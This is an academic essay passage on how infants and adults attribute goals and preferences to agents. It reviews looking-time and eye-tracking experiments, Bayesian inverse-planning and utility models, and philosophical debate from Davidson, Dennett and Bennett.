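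The box touched the same object with or without a handle, so the handle control is good evidence that infants were not just associating the box with that object. It is less clear how the infants interpreted the handle. An adult who saw a stick come through a wall and push a box against one of two toys would probably suspect that someone on the other side wanted that toy, and would be surprised if the stick then went for the other. Either 5-month-olds do not infer a hidden person, or they do but don't expect that person to be consistent.

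### When there is nothing to choose between

Luo and Baillargeon also ran a one-object task, in which the box repeatedly approached the only object present during familiarisation, and a second object was added at test. Infants now looked equally long whether the box approached the old object or the new one. Other laboratories have since found the same with other agents.

Baillargeon and colleagues infer that an approach to the only object present gives no information about how the agent ranks it. If a guest takes the last biscuit on a plate, a ginger one, the host learns that the guest will eat ginger biscuits, but not whether the guest would have taken a chocolate one instead. Similarly, the infants could not tell whether the box approached the object because it liked the object or because there was nothing else to approach. When a second object appeared, they had no grounds for expecting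 either choice.

This explanation gives the unchosen object a role that it does not have in the teleological stance. The box approached the same object in the same way, with no obstacles, whether or not a second object stood nearby, and the second object made no route longer or shorter. Because the action, outcome and constraints were the same in both tasks, the efficiency principle gives no reason for infants to form an expectation in one and not the other. The preference account does predict this difference. It also predicts that when the two corollaries conflict, an agent will keep choosing what it likes even if that takes somewhat more effort, and Scott and Baillargeon found in 2013 that infants expect this.

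However, equal looking in the one-object task has other possible explanations. Hernik and Southgate think the infants never attributed a goal, because an unobstructed approach offers too little evidence of one. In *Nine-months-old infants do not need to know what the agent prefers*, they predicted that an efficient detour to a lone object would be enough. Robson and Kuhlmeier add a third possibility, that infants see the approach as directed at a goal but encode the goal only as "an object", without the features that would let them recognise it later. A second object may prompt infants to encode those features. Robson and Kuhlmeier cite evidence that 9-month-olds seem to need a second object to be present but do not rely on what it is.

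A later experiment by Luo and Baillargeon (2007) helps separate these explanations. Twelve-month-olds could see two objects throughout, but an opaque screen hid one of them from the agent. She repeatedly reached for the object she could see. If she had put the hidden object there herself, and so knew about it, the infants later looked longer when she took it instead of her usual one. If she had no way of knowing about it, they looked equally long whichever object she took, as infants do when an agent has repeatedly reached for the only object present.

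The memory explanation does not easily account for this result, because the infants who showed no expectation had an alternative in full view, which should have prompted them to encode the chosen object's features. The result is also the best evidence in this group that infants attribute mental states, since their expectations depended on what the agent knew. One weakness is that the agent in the knowledge condition had also handled the second object, so those infants had seen her act on both. These infants were also 12 months old, while those who watched the box were 5 months old, so the same explanation may not apply to both.

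Baillargeon and colleagues accept other evidence of preference besides choice. Infants also learn what an agent likes when she shows pleasure at one toy and displeasure at another, or picks only ducks out of a box that contains mostly frogs. With a single toy, it can be enough that the agent makes a necessary effort to get it, or that she follows it to a new position each time. Baillargeon and colleagues suggest that this last kind of evidence, equifinality, may be a special case of effort. These additions make the account more plausible but also harder to test. A necessary detour to a lone object now counts as evidence of a preference on this account, and it already counted as evidence of a goal on the teleological view, so both accounts lead to the same expectation at test.

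### One stable choice is not an ordering

In these tasks, infants expect only modest consistency. After seeing an agent take A when A and B were available, they expect it to take A when both are available again. A task with one pair cannot test whether choices across pairs are coherent. The hand whose choices among ball, bear and cup formed a cycle would look consistent in a task that used any one of the three pairs.

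If an agent has repeatedly chosen A over B, and a new object C then replaces B, infants still expect the agent to choose A. A consistent preference for A over B does not, however, imply a preference for A over C, because someone who prefers tea to coffee may well prefer hot chocolate to both. The infants seem to attribute a general liking for A, which is a reasonable basis for predicting the agent's choice.

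There is evidence that infants can keep track of an actor's choices across several pairs of objects. Robson and Kuhlmeier describe a study in which 9-month-olds saw an actor choose A over B, and B over C. At test, the infants looked longer when the actor went against the earlier choice for the pair shown. Since B was chosen in only one of its two pairs, the infants were not simply sorting objects into wanted and unwanted. But the test used only pairs they had already seen, so they did not have to work out what the actor would do with A and C.

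In a study by Mou and others, 16-month-olds watched an agent choose a red football over a yellow one three times, and then the yellow one over a green one three times. The infants expected her to choose red over green, a pair she had not yet encountered. Baillargeon and colleagues conclude that the infants had attributed an ordered set of preferences to her. There is also a simpler explanation. The agent had taken the red ball every time it was available and had never taken the green one, so an infant who remembered only that would expect the same choice. A series of five balls would be a better test. The second and fourth would each have been chosen over one neighbour and rejected for the other, so counting how often each was chosen would not predict the choice between them.

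Infants of this age may also treat agents differently when their choices are intransitive. In *Infants' selective imitation of a transitive agent and an intransitive agent*, Luo, Pattanakul and colleagues (2022) regard transitive choices as a form of reliability, which might affect whether infants learn from someone. In *Do infants selectively imitate a transitive and an intransitive agent?*, a University of Missouri study, markedly more 16-month-olds copied a new action from an agent whose choices had been transitive than from one whose choices had not. If so, they notice intransitive choices and are less willing to learn from the agent who makes them. They could still think that each of her reaches had a goal. Five-month-olds expect a box to stick with its choice, but have so far shown no sign of caring whether an agent's preferences are transitive.

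## The utility view, and the claim that goals require coherent preferences

An observer can predict how an agent will reach its goal by assuming that it is efficient, and which goal it will choose by assuming that it is consistent. The two predictions can conflict, for instance when the agent's favorite toy is at the top of a steep ramp and another toy is within reach. *The naïve utility calculus* (Jara-Ettinger, Gweon and colleagues, 2016) proposes that observers settle such cases with a single assumption, that agents choose whatever gives them the most reward minus cost.

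Some philosophers tie goals more closely to rational choice, holding that we can credit an agent with a goal only if its preferences and beliefs as a whole more or less fit together. The psychological theory doesn't show that they are right. An agent with a fixed reward for every outcome automatically has coherent preferences, but observers might calculate as if agents were coherent even if having a goal doesn't require coherence.

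### Reward minus cost

Suppose that an agent takes action a and reaches outcome g. Its utility is

U(a, g) = R(g) − C(a),

where R(g) is the reward of the outcome to that agent and C(a) is the cost of the action. For a plan with several steps, the observer adds up the rewards along the way and subtracts the cost of each step. A perfect chooser would always pick the plan with the highest utility, and would stay put if every plan cost more than it was worth.

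Real agents misjudge things, so the theory assumes a noisy chooser:

P(a given g) ∝ exp(β × U(a, g)).

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", and the observer rescales the results so that the probabilities of all available actions add up to 1. β measures how reliably the agent picks the better option. At β = 0 the agent chooses at random, and at a very high β it almost always picks the better option. With only two options, the probability of choosing the better one is 1/(1 + exp(−βd)), where d is the difference in utility between them.

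These formulas go from a goal to an action. To go from an action to a goal, the observer uses Bayes' rule:

P(g given a) ∝ P(a given g) × P(g).

A goal is more probable if it would have made the observed action likely and if it was already plausible beforehand. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, call this inference **inverse planning** because the observer runs a model of planning backwards. Their models include the goal and the physical environment but no separate representation of the agent's beliefs. The researchers took this structure from the teleological stance, so an observer could use the formulas without attributing mental states to the agent.

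Jara-Ettinger and colleagues stress that the naive utility calculus is a theory of how people think others act, not of how people actually act. They note that utility theory fails to predict many real economic decisions, and compare the naive utility calculus to our everyday understanding of physics, which is wrong in detail but good enough for catching a ball.

### A worked illustration

In this invented example, a dot reaches a target four times, each time by a curved detour around a wall. Pushing straight through the wall would have a utility 2 units lower than taking the detour, and β is 1. The observer gives a probability of one half to each of two hypotheses: the dot's goal is to reach the target, or the dot is aimless and takes each path half the time.

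If the dot has the goal, the probability of one detour is 1/(1 + e⁻²), or about 0.88, and the probability of four in a row is 0.88⁴, or about 0.60. An aimless dot has a 0.5⁴, or 0.0625, probability of making four detours. The probability that the dot has the goal is therefore 0.60/(0.60 + 0.0625), or about 0.91.

Now suppose there was never a wall, so the straight path takes 2 units less effort than the detour. A dot with the goal would make each detour with probability only 0.12. The observer can also use her conclusion to predict what the dot will do next if the way is clear.

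| | Wall in the way | No wall |
|---|---|---|
| Four detours, if the dot has the goal | 0.60 | 0.0002 |
| Four detours, if the dot is aimless | 0.0625 | 0.0625 |
| Probability of the goal after four detours | 0.91 | 0.003 |
| Probability that the next move on a clear path is straight | 0.84 | 0.50 |

The last row matches the looking times in the jumping-circle experiment, where only the infants who had seen necessary jumps seemed to expect a straight approach.

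The match depends on which hypotheses the observer considers. Suppose she adds a third, that the dot always takes the curved path, and gives each of the three a probability of one third. This habit predicts four detours with certainty, so it becomes more probable than the goal, and the probability that the next move will be straight falls to about 0.34. More repetitions with the wall in place would favour the habit even more. But if the wall disappeared and the dot then went straight, that one move would rule out the habit. Seeing the path change with the situation is therefore much more informative than seeing the same path again. Infants who expect the change before they have seen it must start out with a bias towards goals, at least in this model.

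### Adults watching mazes

*Bayesian models of human action understanding* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2005) used inverse planning to predict what an agent will do when its constraints change, as infants have to do in a detour task. In their 2009 experiments, Baker and colleagues tested inverse planning on adults with more detailed measurements. Sixteen adults watched a small circle move through a grid 17 squares wide and nine high, which contained a wall and three possible destinations, A, B and C. When the animation paused, they rated how likely each destination was. The model assigned a cost of 1 to a horizontal or vertical step and √2 to a diagonal one.

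The adults took into account paths the circle could have taken but didn't. In one maze, the circle went round the end of a solid wall, on a path that suited both A and B. In another, it took the same path, but the wall had a gap that offered a shortcut to B. The adults gave B lower ratings in this second maze, because a circle heading there should have used the gap.

Baker and colleagues compared three versions of the model against a simple rule, that the goal is whatever the circle has just moved towards. The table shows each one's correlation with people's ratings, where 1 is a perfect match. In the second experiment, participants saw the whole path and judged what the goal had been at an earlier point. In the third, they saw up to four complete paths and predicted the route from a new starting place.

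| | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Goal may change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Goal with a possible stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Most recent movement | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The first column alone would be weak support for inverse planning, because the simple rule did almost as well as the best model. The rule and the model differed mainly when the latest steps were ambiguous between A and B but the earlier path was not. People used the earlier path, which the rule ignores. In the third experiment, the changing-goal model failed because it was too flexible. It treated each unexplained bend as a change of goal, and so predicted more changes.

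The researchers had told these adults that they were watching intelligent aliens and, in the first experiment, that each alien was moving towards a goal, so the adults did not have to decide whether the circle had a goal. The results are good evidence about how adults work out which goal an agent has, but they don't show what leads adults to attribute a goal in the first place.

### Six-month-olds and unnecessary height

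Liu and Spelke (2017), in *Six-month-old infants expect agents to minimize the cost of their actions*, tested the cruder explanation of the jumping-circle results, that infants merely expect things to go straight when nothing is in the way. Twenty 6-month-olds habituated to a red ball jumping over barriers that were 6, 5 and 3 units high. At test, the ball cleared a barrier only 1 unit high, with either a new, low jump or the highest jump from habituation.

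The infants looked longer at the high jump (an average of 16.2 seconds against 11.4, p = .005), even though it was the familiar one. A second group of 20 saw the same movements, but with every barrier beyond the goal, where it blocked nothing. This group showed no reliable difference in looking time (11.2 seconds for the high jump and 12.8 for the low one). The difference between the groups was significant (p = .042), but it was no longer significant when one influential infant was removed (p = .081).

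A third group of 20 infants first saw the pointless jumps, and then the short barrier landed between the ball and its goal. They looked longer at the high jump (12.5 seconds against 10.2, p = .009), so they seem to have expected efficiency from an agent that had never shown any. This also suggests that the first group had not simply learned during the experiment that this ball jumps as high as it needs to.

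The worked illustration above can't accommodate this. An observer who has seen four pointless detours has almost abandoned the idea that the agent has a goal, and so should have no expectation about how it will move when a new obstacle appears. Liu and Spelke suggest that infants hold an "overhypothesis", a general assumption that agents minimise costs, which they apply afresh when the constraints change. To match this, the model's observer would have to allow that an agent whose movements made no sense in one situation may start pursuing a goal in another. Infants therefore attribute goals more readily than Gergely and Csibra's test of a single action implies, since they do so even when the agent has acted inefficiently before.

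Liu and Spelke acknowledge that the infants may have been comparing only the length or indirectness of the paths. The experiment shows that 6-month-olds are sensitive to how wasteful an action is, but not that they think about effort.

### What an agent is willing to pay

If observers subtract costs from rewards, they should infer how much an agent values something from how much it will do to get it. *Ten-month-old infants infer the value of goals from the costs of actions* (Liu, Ullman and colleagues, 2017) tested this with 80 infants. In the first experiment, an agent jumped a low barrier to reach one character but refused to jump a medium one. To reach a second character, it jumped the medium barrier but refused a high one. At test, the agent stood between the two characters on level ground and approached one of them.

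Suppose that crossing the barriers takes 1, 2 and 3 units of effort. An agent that makes 1 unit of effort to reach the first character but refuses to make 2 must value that character at between 1 and 2. If it makes 2 units of effort for the second character but refuses to make 3, it must value that one at between 2 and 3, so it should choose the second when both take the same effort. Without the refusals, the first character might have been worth 10 to an agent that happened to face only a low barrier.

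The infants looked longer when the agent chose the character it had made less effort to reach. Counting choices could not explain this, because the agent had approached and refused each character equally often. Efficiency could not explain it either, since each jump was an appropriate way of clearing its barrier.

| Obstacle | Infants | Agent chose the character it had done less for | Agent chose the character it had done more for |
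|---|---|---|---|
| Barriers of different heights | 24 | 28.4 seconds | 21.8 seconds |
| Ramps of different steepness | 24 | 30.9 seconds | 27.1 seconds |
| Trenches of different widths | 32 | 23.1 seconds | 17.5 seconds |

The ramps ruled out distance or speed of travel as the explanation, and the trenches ruled out height. All three differences were significant, although the second and third tests were one-tailed, meaning that the researchers had predicted the direction beforehand. The combined result of the three experiments was strong (p < .001). In every experiment, however, the preferred character was paired with larger obstacles, both those the agent crossed and those it refused to cross. Infants might have treated the two characters differently at test because they found the scenes with larger obstacles more gripping. Still, an inference about effort is the more natural explanation,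 because the results were consistent across such different obstacles.

Efficiency and preference now turn out to be two cases of one calculation. The difference in utility between two options is

(R₁ − R₂) − (C₁ − C₂).

In a detour task, both paths lead to the same outcome, so the rewards cancel and the agent should take the path that requires less effort. In a two-object choice task, both reaches take about the same effort, so the effort cancels and the choice shows which object is worth more. When neither cancels, the agent has to weigh reward against effort. If a toy is worth 5 units more than the other and takes 2 units more effort to reach, its advantage is 3, and an agent with β = 1 will choose it about 95% of the time. The formula also fits infants' equal looking in the one-object task, since an approach to a lone object shows only that the object is worth more than the effort of approaching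 it.

Liu and colleagues found that a model with both costs and rewards could explain their own results and earlier findings from detour and choice tasks, while models with only costs, only rewards or particular visual cues could not. A rival theory could still explain each finding, but it would need a separate reason for each.

Later work has extended the idea to older infants and to other drawbacks of an action. *Infants expect an agent to choose a goal that can be reached* describes an eye-tracking study in which 14- to 16-month-olds looked more towards whichever of two identical outcomes was easier to achieve. Liu et al. (2022) had an agent jump over trenches of different depths. The jumps were physically identical and never failed, so only the danger varied. Infants of 12 to 15 months inferred that the agent preferred the goal it took greater risks for, but 10-month-olds did not consistently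 make this inference. Younger infants may use the same calculation but consider fewer kinds of drawback.

By the age of five, children understand that a choice may not reflect a preference. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues describe a puppet that chose crackers over cookies when the two were equally close, and cookies over crackers when the cookies were closer. It had chosen each treat once, but children concluded that it preferred crackers. When two puppets took cookies from a low box and left the crackers on a high one, children inferred that the puppet known to prefer crackers was the one that couldn't climb.

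The theory's flexibility is also its main weakness, because almost any behaviour is rational given suitable rewards. In the worked illustration, a dot that got 4 units of reward from the curved movement itself would detour on a clear path as reliably as an ordinary dot detours round a wall. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues accept that an action can be rational under several interpretations, and propose that people assume by default that actions are costly and outcomes rewarding. That default serves much of the purpose that the efficiency principle serves in Gergely and Csibra's theory.

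### Preferences that go round in a circle

An observer who assigns each object a fixed reward assumes that the agent acts efficiently, chooses consistently and has transitive preferences. If an agent preferred the ball to the bear, the bear to the cup and the cup to the ball, no three numbers could represent how much it valued each object.

The classic argument against such preferences is the **money pump**. Suppose the agent starts with the cup and will pay a penny to exchange any object for one it prefers. It pays a trader a penny to exchange the cup for the bear, another to exchange the bear for the ball, and a third to exchange the ball for the cup. It now has the cup again and is three pence poorer. After a hundred rounds, it will have lost £3.

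This is a fairly good argument that cyclic preferences are bad for the agent, at least if it doesn't foresee the later trades, but it gives little reason to think the agent has no goals. The trader profits only because the agent reliably wants the bear when it has the cup, and at each step an onlooker can say what the agent paid the penny for.

The utility view's model of a noisy chooser is surprisingly bad at predicting circular preferences. Suppose a hand chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, ten times out of ten for each pair. The model fits these choices best by giving all three objects the same reward, which means it predicts each choice with only 50% probability. A child who remembered which object the hand chose from each pair would predict the hand perfectly. So an observer can successfully attribute a goal to each of an agent's reaches even when the agent's preferences form a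 circle.

### Davidson: no attitude on its own

The philosopher Donald Davidson had a deeper reason for tying goals to coherence. Suppose a woman opens an umbrella as she leaves a house. She may want to stay dry and believe that umbrellas keep off rain. But she would do the same if she wanted to get wet and believed that umbrellas attract rain. Her action alone doesn't show what she wants or believes, because an interpreter who attributes a different belief to her can attribute a different desire to match.

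Davidson's solution was the **principle of charity**. The interpreter assumes that the woman's beliefs are mostly true and that her beliefs and preferences mostly fit together, which rules out the second explanation. Davidson thought that a belief or desire's connections to others partly determine which belief or desire it is. For example, he questioned how sure we can be that some of the ancients believed the earth was flat. Our earth is a large, cool body that circles a hot star, and he doubted that someone who believed none of this was thinking about the earth at all. An interpreter who found no rational pattern would have no grounds for attributing one belief or desire rather than another. Davidson also thought that this separated psychology from physics, because an astronomer doesn't have to assume that planets are rational.

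If Davidson is right, an observer who has seen a single efficient action cannot yet attribute a desire. However, his argument requires only a largely rational pattern. A person with one set of circular preferences among thousands of sensible ones would easily meet that requirement, so the argument does not support requiring strict transitivity.

*Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* objects that an interpreter can use the principle of charity to preserve transitivity whatever the agent does. Choices are made one after another, so whenever they seem to form a circle, the interpreter can say that the agent's tastes have changed, and the requirement then excludes nothing. Baker and colleagues' third experiment illustrates the problem with this move, because the model that allowed the goal to change at any point was also bad at predicting what people expected next. For coherence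 to rule anything out, the interpreter has to limit how often tastes may change.

Gibson (2010), in *Freud, Modularity, and the Principle of Charity*, rejects the requirement more directly, arguing that we can conceive of psychological modules, specialised parts of a mind, that are too irrational for charity to apply. Davidson worked with Patrick Suppes on a formal model of choice whose predictions failed, but he continued to treat rationality as a condition of having attitudes. This was consistent, because a general framework for interpretation can survive the failure of one precise model. But this also makes it hard to say what evidence would count against the framework.

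Davidson's argument has less force against goal attribution in the minimal sense. The woman's choice of umbrella is ambiguous because the interpreter can vary the beliefs attributed to her. An infant who uses the teleological stance takes the constraints from the scene itself, so she attributes no beliefs that could be varied. She still has to assume that jumping takes effort the circle would rather avoid, but this is a single default about actions, and it doesn't require her to know how the circle ranks everything else.

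### Dennett: whatever works

Daniel Dennett also started from rationality but required less of the agent. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) distinguishes three strategies for predicting what something will do. With the physical stance, we use its composition and the laws of physics. With the design stance, we assume it will work as designed, which is how most people predict an alarm clock. With the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want in its position, and predict that it will act accordingly. We begin by assuming perfect rationality and "revise downward" as we find mistakes.

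Taking the intentional stance can reveal a pattern that physical detail would obscure. In the essay that appears in Lancaster University's *The intentional stance*, Dennett writes that patterns in human affairs persist despite physical disturbances that might as well be random. A guest who has promised to come to dinner will probably arrive, whether by bus, by taxi or on foot. This is close to equifinality, and it explains why goals are useful for prediction. Someone who tracked only the guest's movements would have to make a new prediction each time a closed road changed the route.

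Dennett's most controversial claim is that anything whose behaviour the strategy predicts reliably and in great variety is a believer "in the fullest sense of the word", with nothing more required. He notes that the strategy works on mammals, fish and clams, and, more modestly, on a thermostat, which turns off the boiler when it "comes to believe" that the room is warm enough. It even works on lightning, which an electrician told him always wants to find the best way to ground but sometimes gets tricked into taking a second-best path.

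### Rivers and thermostats

Rivers and thermostats provide the best argument against minimal criteria for goals. Water reaches the sea from many springs, and if a landslide blocks the valley, the water rises behind it and spills over at the lowest point. A thermostat brings a room back to 20 degrees after a frosty night or an open window. Each reaches the same end state under varied conditions, and the river gets past an obstacle that would have stopped James's iron filings. If efficient action over varied paths were enough for a goal, the river would apparently have the goal of reaching the sea. Almost nobody believes this, so a goal seems to require something more, which a defender of the more demanding view will say is a coherent set of beliefs and preferences.

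But requiring coherent preferences does not exclude thermostats or flowing water. If we infer preferences from behaviour, a thermostat set to 20 degrees prefers 19 to 18 and 20 to 19, and therefore 20 to 18. Water also consistently prefers lower ground to higher. Neither has the circular preferences that would let a trader charge it for a series of swaps that leaves it where it started. A person looking for a flat to rent might have such preferences, favouring the first flat over the second, the second over the third, and the third over the first. Requiring transitive preferences would exclude this person but not the thermostat, even though the person has a much better claim to be pursuing a goal.

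A different reply is that a criterion for attributing a goal is not the same as a condition for having one. Smoke is good evidence of fire, but fire doesn't consist of smoke, and a smoke machine can fool us. Infants may likewise use efficiency to attribute goals even if efficiency isn't what makes something have a goal. In the experiments, they treat the drawing of a jumping circle as if it had a goal, though it has none. This doesn't refute the theory that infants use efficiency, and neither does the example of a river.

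This reply protects the psychological theory, but it doesn't answer the philosophical question of what having a goal requires. Dennett also can't give it, because he holds that successful prediction is what makes something a believer. And a criterion has to be reasonably reliable, so efficiency would be of little use to infants if it led them to attribute goals to every stream and falling leaf.

Defining efficiency by comparing an action with the available alternatives already removes part of the problem. Water at a given point on a slope can move in only one way, so it is efficient only in the trivial sense that it has no alternatives. In a valley with no outlet, it will collect in a lake and stay there, even if the sea lies just beyond a low ridge. An observer therefore needs some reason to think that the mover could have done otherwise. Five-month-olds may look for such a reason, since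 they stopped expecting consistent choices from a box when a handle made it unclear whether the box controlled its own movement.

Comparing hypotheses further reduces the risk of attributing goals to things like rivers. Baker and colleagues proposed that observers weigh a goal against other explanations of a movement, such as that the moving thing is an inanimate object. Gravity and the shape of the land predict a river's course at least as well as the goal of reaching the sea does, and they also predict that water will collect in a lake, so an observer who knows about gravity doesn't need the goal to explain the river's movement.

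The thermostat is a harder case because it has two options and usually takes the right one. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* (Bennett, 1993) gives the best answer. Jonathan Bennett agrees with much of Dennett's view but adds a **unity condition**, which lets us explain behaviour by wants and thoughts only if this unites episodes that no single mechanism unites. He imagines an animal that waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical in the water. One stimulus and one response cover all the facts, so there is no need to say that it wants food. Another animal gets food in many ways, in response to many sights and smells, and these episodes have in common only that each tends to bring it food. Saying that this animal wants food unites the episodes and supports predictions such as "it will go after that rabbit somehow", which no list of stimuli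 and responses would supply.

The thermostat fails this test. Its behaviour depends on the temperature at its sensor, so a candle under the sensor will make it switch off the heating even if the room is freezing. It also won't close a window or call an electrician. We can predict all of this from the simple mechanism, but would get some of it wrong if we assumed the thermostat had the goal of a warm room. Researchers have since used related comparisons to develop formal measures of goal-directedness, including for AI systems.

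Bennett's condition requires variety in both circumstances and means, so it is close to equifinality, but it also requires that no simpler account cover the same cases. It doesn't require the agent's preferences to be transitive. An animal that preferred one food to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first could easily satisfy it. Bennett accepts that this makes the attribution of wants a matter of degree, and that some things meet the condition too weakly to be credited with wants at all. By this standard, an infant who has watched a circle jump the same wall repeatedly has very little evidence that it has a goal. When she expects it to go straight once the wall is gone, she is guessing that it is the kind of thing whose behaviour a goal would unify.

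## The sceptical view: infants may track paths and habits instead of goals

In most of these experiments, infants watched one event several times before the test, such as a circle jumping over a wall or a hand taking a particular toy. An infant could learn from this what usually happens next without understanding what the action is for. Markus Paulus and other sceptics think such learning explains much of the apparent goal attribution in the first year. Other researchers accept that infants understand goals but think they learn about them by acting. On that view, an infant who can't yet reach for a toy should not understand the goal of someone else's reach.

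### Learning from repetition and learning from one's own body

The case for frequency learning starts from the undisputed finding that six-month-olds quickly learn on which side of a screen a hidden object will reappear. People mostly do what they did last time, so an infant who looks where the hand went before will usually be right. She will also be faster than one who first has to work out the person's goal. She can do this without any notion of efficiency or preference, and without being able to tell agents from other moving things.

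Some direct evidence also supports the sceptical view. Paulus and colleagues found in 2011 that 9-month-olds looked ahead to the path an agent had taken before. In the same group's version of the jumping-circle experiment, infants' predictions did not match their looking times. Schuwerk and Paulus later reported that even adults looked ahead to an agent's efficient action only after they had seen it often. In *What do infants understand of others' action?* (2014), Uithol and Paulus argue more generally that "action understanding" is a label for a mix of association and prediction mechanisms.

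On the motor-experience account, infants predict where someone's movement will end by using the processes that plan their own movements, so they can't predict an action they can't perform. Ambrosini, Reddy and colleagues (2013), in *Looking Ahead*, argue that infants' anticipation closely tracks their own motor skills. Infants begin to anticipate the whole-hand grasp and the pincer grip in the same order as they master them. To move an object from one place to another, infants must coordinate reaching, grasping and placing, which they manage at around nine or ten months. This could explain why some studies find that 10- and 12-month-olds look ahead to where a moved object will end up, while 6-month-olds do not.

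Such parallels are weak evidence, because older infants are better at most things. Training studies are more informative. Chung, Filippi and Woodward (2024), in *Infant action understanding*, gave 80 nine-month-olds practice with a tool, either before or after a test of whether they would imitate someone's goal. Practising first improved their results, mainly among infants who had been less skilled at using one thing to get another.

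The accounts differ most clearly over unfamiliar agents and over actions that the infant can't perform.

| | A new kind of agent, such as a box | An action the infant cannot perform | A familiar detour, with the obstacle now gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency learning | No expectation at first, then more of whatever it has done | Predictable if she has seen it often | The detour again |
| Motor experience | Little or no goal attribution if it moves unlike her own body | No goal attribution | A direct approach, but only for movements she can make |
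| Teleological stance | A goal, if the movement is efficient | A goal, if the movement is efficient | A direct approach |

The frequency account alone does not predict a definite result in the two-object choice task, because an infant who has seen a hand go left to a ball six times has seen it go equally often to the left side and to the ball. Paulus and his collaborators get a definite prediction by also assuming that infants mainly track the path in the first years of life.

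### Eyes on the old path

If infants track paths, they should look to the old location when the two objects swap places. Cannon and Woodward found that 11-month-olds instead looked ahead to the object that a hand had taken before. Ganglmayer, Attig and colleagues (2019), in *Infants' perception of goal-directed actions*, tried to reproduce this finding in two laboratories. The first laboratory began with an animated fish and changed the display step by step until it matched Cannon and Woodward's. The full set of original films was not available, so the researchers filmed new ones with the same kinds of toys and matched the timing to one of the old films.

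All the infants in the first laboratory were 12 months old. The table shows how many times they looked ahead to each object after the swap, when the agent had stopped or disappeared before showing which way it would go.

| What the infants watched | Infants | Looks to the old place | Looks to the old object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fish that passed behind a screen | 24 | 51 | 28 |
| Fish in full view | 24 | 47 | 37 |
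| Hand and animated toys | 32 | 65 | 45 |
| The same, with the original timing | 32 | 83 | 36 |
| Hand filmed to match the original | 32 | 66 | 44 |

The second laboratory tested 34 11-month-old infants with a film of a hand and one of an animated pig. Across all six experiments, 178 infants looked to the old place 423 times and to the old object 258 times. The pooled effect was small to moderate, but unlikely to be due to chance (r = −0.24, p = .002).

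The evidence against Cannon and Woodward's result is stronger than the evidence for path tracking. In the closest replication of their experiment, the difference between 66 and 44 looks was significant only when the researchers counted every look separately, with up to four from each infant. The difference was not significant when they compared scores for individual infants (p = .13). When they scored the data in nearly the same way as Cannon and Woodward, the infants performed at chance. So the infants in that experiment reliably predicted neither the goal nor the old path.

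The adult results from the second laboratory are a bigger problem for the sceptical interpretation. When the adults watched the pig, they looked ahead to its goal. When they watched the hand, they looked to the old place, where it would have taken the wrong object. Presumably these adults, most of them students, knew that a hand reaches for things. So a person can look to the old place and still understand goals, at least in this display. Ganglmayer and colleagues acknowledge that the adult result casts doubt on the method. They suggest that a hand filmed from above against a blank background may be too abstract, and note that some studies showing the whole person found goal-based predictions in infants. They also cite an earlier experiment in which the same kind of film produced goal-based predictions in adults, so the adult evidence is mixed.

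The consistency view had relied on Cannon and Woodward for evidence that infants predict an agent's choice and don't just react to it. The replication still makes that evidence much weaker. Results from older children are also inconsistent. In studies that Ganglmayer and colleagues review, 21-month-olds anticipated the goal on the first test trial but not the second, and two-year-olds showed no systematic pattern.

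### One group of infants, two results

Daum, Attig and colleagues (2012), in *Actions Seen through Babies' Eyes*, measured both looking time and anticipatory gaze in the same 24 nine-month-olds, so differences between the two measures could not be due to different laboratories testing different infants. The infants watched a fish swim behind a round screen and come out towards either a duck or a turtle. After eight repetitions, the two animals swapped places.

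After the fish arrived, 19 of the 24 infants looked longer if it had gone to the new animal by the old path (9.6 seconds on average, against 7.3 for the old animal, p = .02), which matches Woodward's result. But while the fish was still behind the screen in the first test trial, only six infants looked ahead to where it would appear if it were heading for its old goal.

The contrast between 19 and six exaggerates the difference, because nine of the infants made no prediction in time. Of the 15 who did, six looked ahead to the goal and nine to the old place, a split that could easily be chance in such a small group. Daum and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment, which measured only gaze, with 24 people in each of five age groups. At nine months, infants looked ahead to the goal in 25% of the valid test trials and to the old place in 48%. The figures were similar at 12 months, and at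 two years children looked ahead to each about equally often. By three years the pattern had reversed, with 58% for the goal and 27% for the old place, and adults looked ahead to the goal even more consistently.

Daum and colleagues offer two explanations. Infants may need more time than a moving agent allows, so they work out the goal only after the action is over. Or they may process where things are and what they are in separate systems, with the faster "where" system controlling their eyes until the two become integrated. Giving two-year-olds extra time in a related search task did not help them, which is some evidence against the first explanation.

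These results are a problem for both sides. Researchers who credit infants with expectations about goals usually say that infants predict what an agent will do. These infants seem to have noticed that the fish had gone to the wrong animal without having predicted that it would go to the right one, which is a weaker achievement, closer to finding an action odd afterwards. But sceptics can't infer from an infant's gaze that she has no information about the goal, because most of these infants responded to a change of goal a few seconds later.

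A sceptic can argue that the looking times did not depend on goals. During the repetitions, infants spent 45% of their looking time on the animal the fish visited and only 15% on the other one. At test, they again looked mostly at whichever animal the fish was next to. They may therefore have looked longer when the fish went to the other animal only because it drew their attention to something they had hardly examined. Daum and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but point out that the same explanation should apply when a rod touches a toy, and in Woodward's experiments it did not. This is a reasonable answer for the choice task in general, although their own experiment had no such control.

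They favour the view that judging a finished action by its goal is a step towards using goals to predict actions. Their evidence is that all six infants who looked ahead to the goal were among the 19 who looked longer at the new animal. But if the two responses were unrelated, this overlap would still happen about one time in five, so it is weak evidence.

### The looking-time record

The path-tracking account explains the detour task much less well. If infants only learn what a circle usually does, the unfamiliar straight approach should surprise them, yet in the original experiment they looked longer at the familiar jump. That experiment was small, as were most of those that followed it. In *Teleological Stance*, a thesis at UiT The Arctic University of Norway, Wik (2021) pooled results from 15 papers published between 1995 and 2019, covering 1,020 infants aged three to 15 months. Wik's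 supervisor, Mikołaj Hernik, has himself published on the teleological stance.

In 36 conditions where infants first saw an efficient action, they later looked longer, on average, at the inefficient one (d = 0.43). In 17 control conditions where the first action was inefficient, the average effect was close to zero (d = −0.07, p = .32). The difference between the two sets was significant. This is fairly strong evidence against the idea that infants just enjoy watching curved movements.

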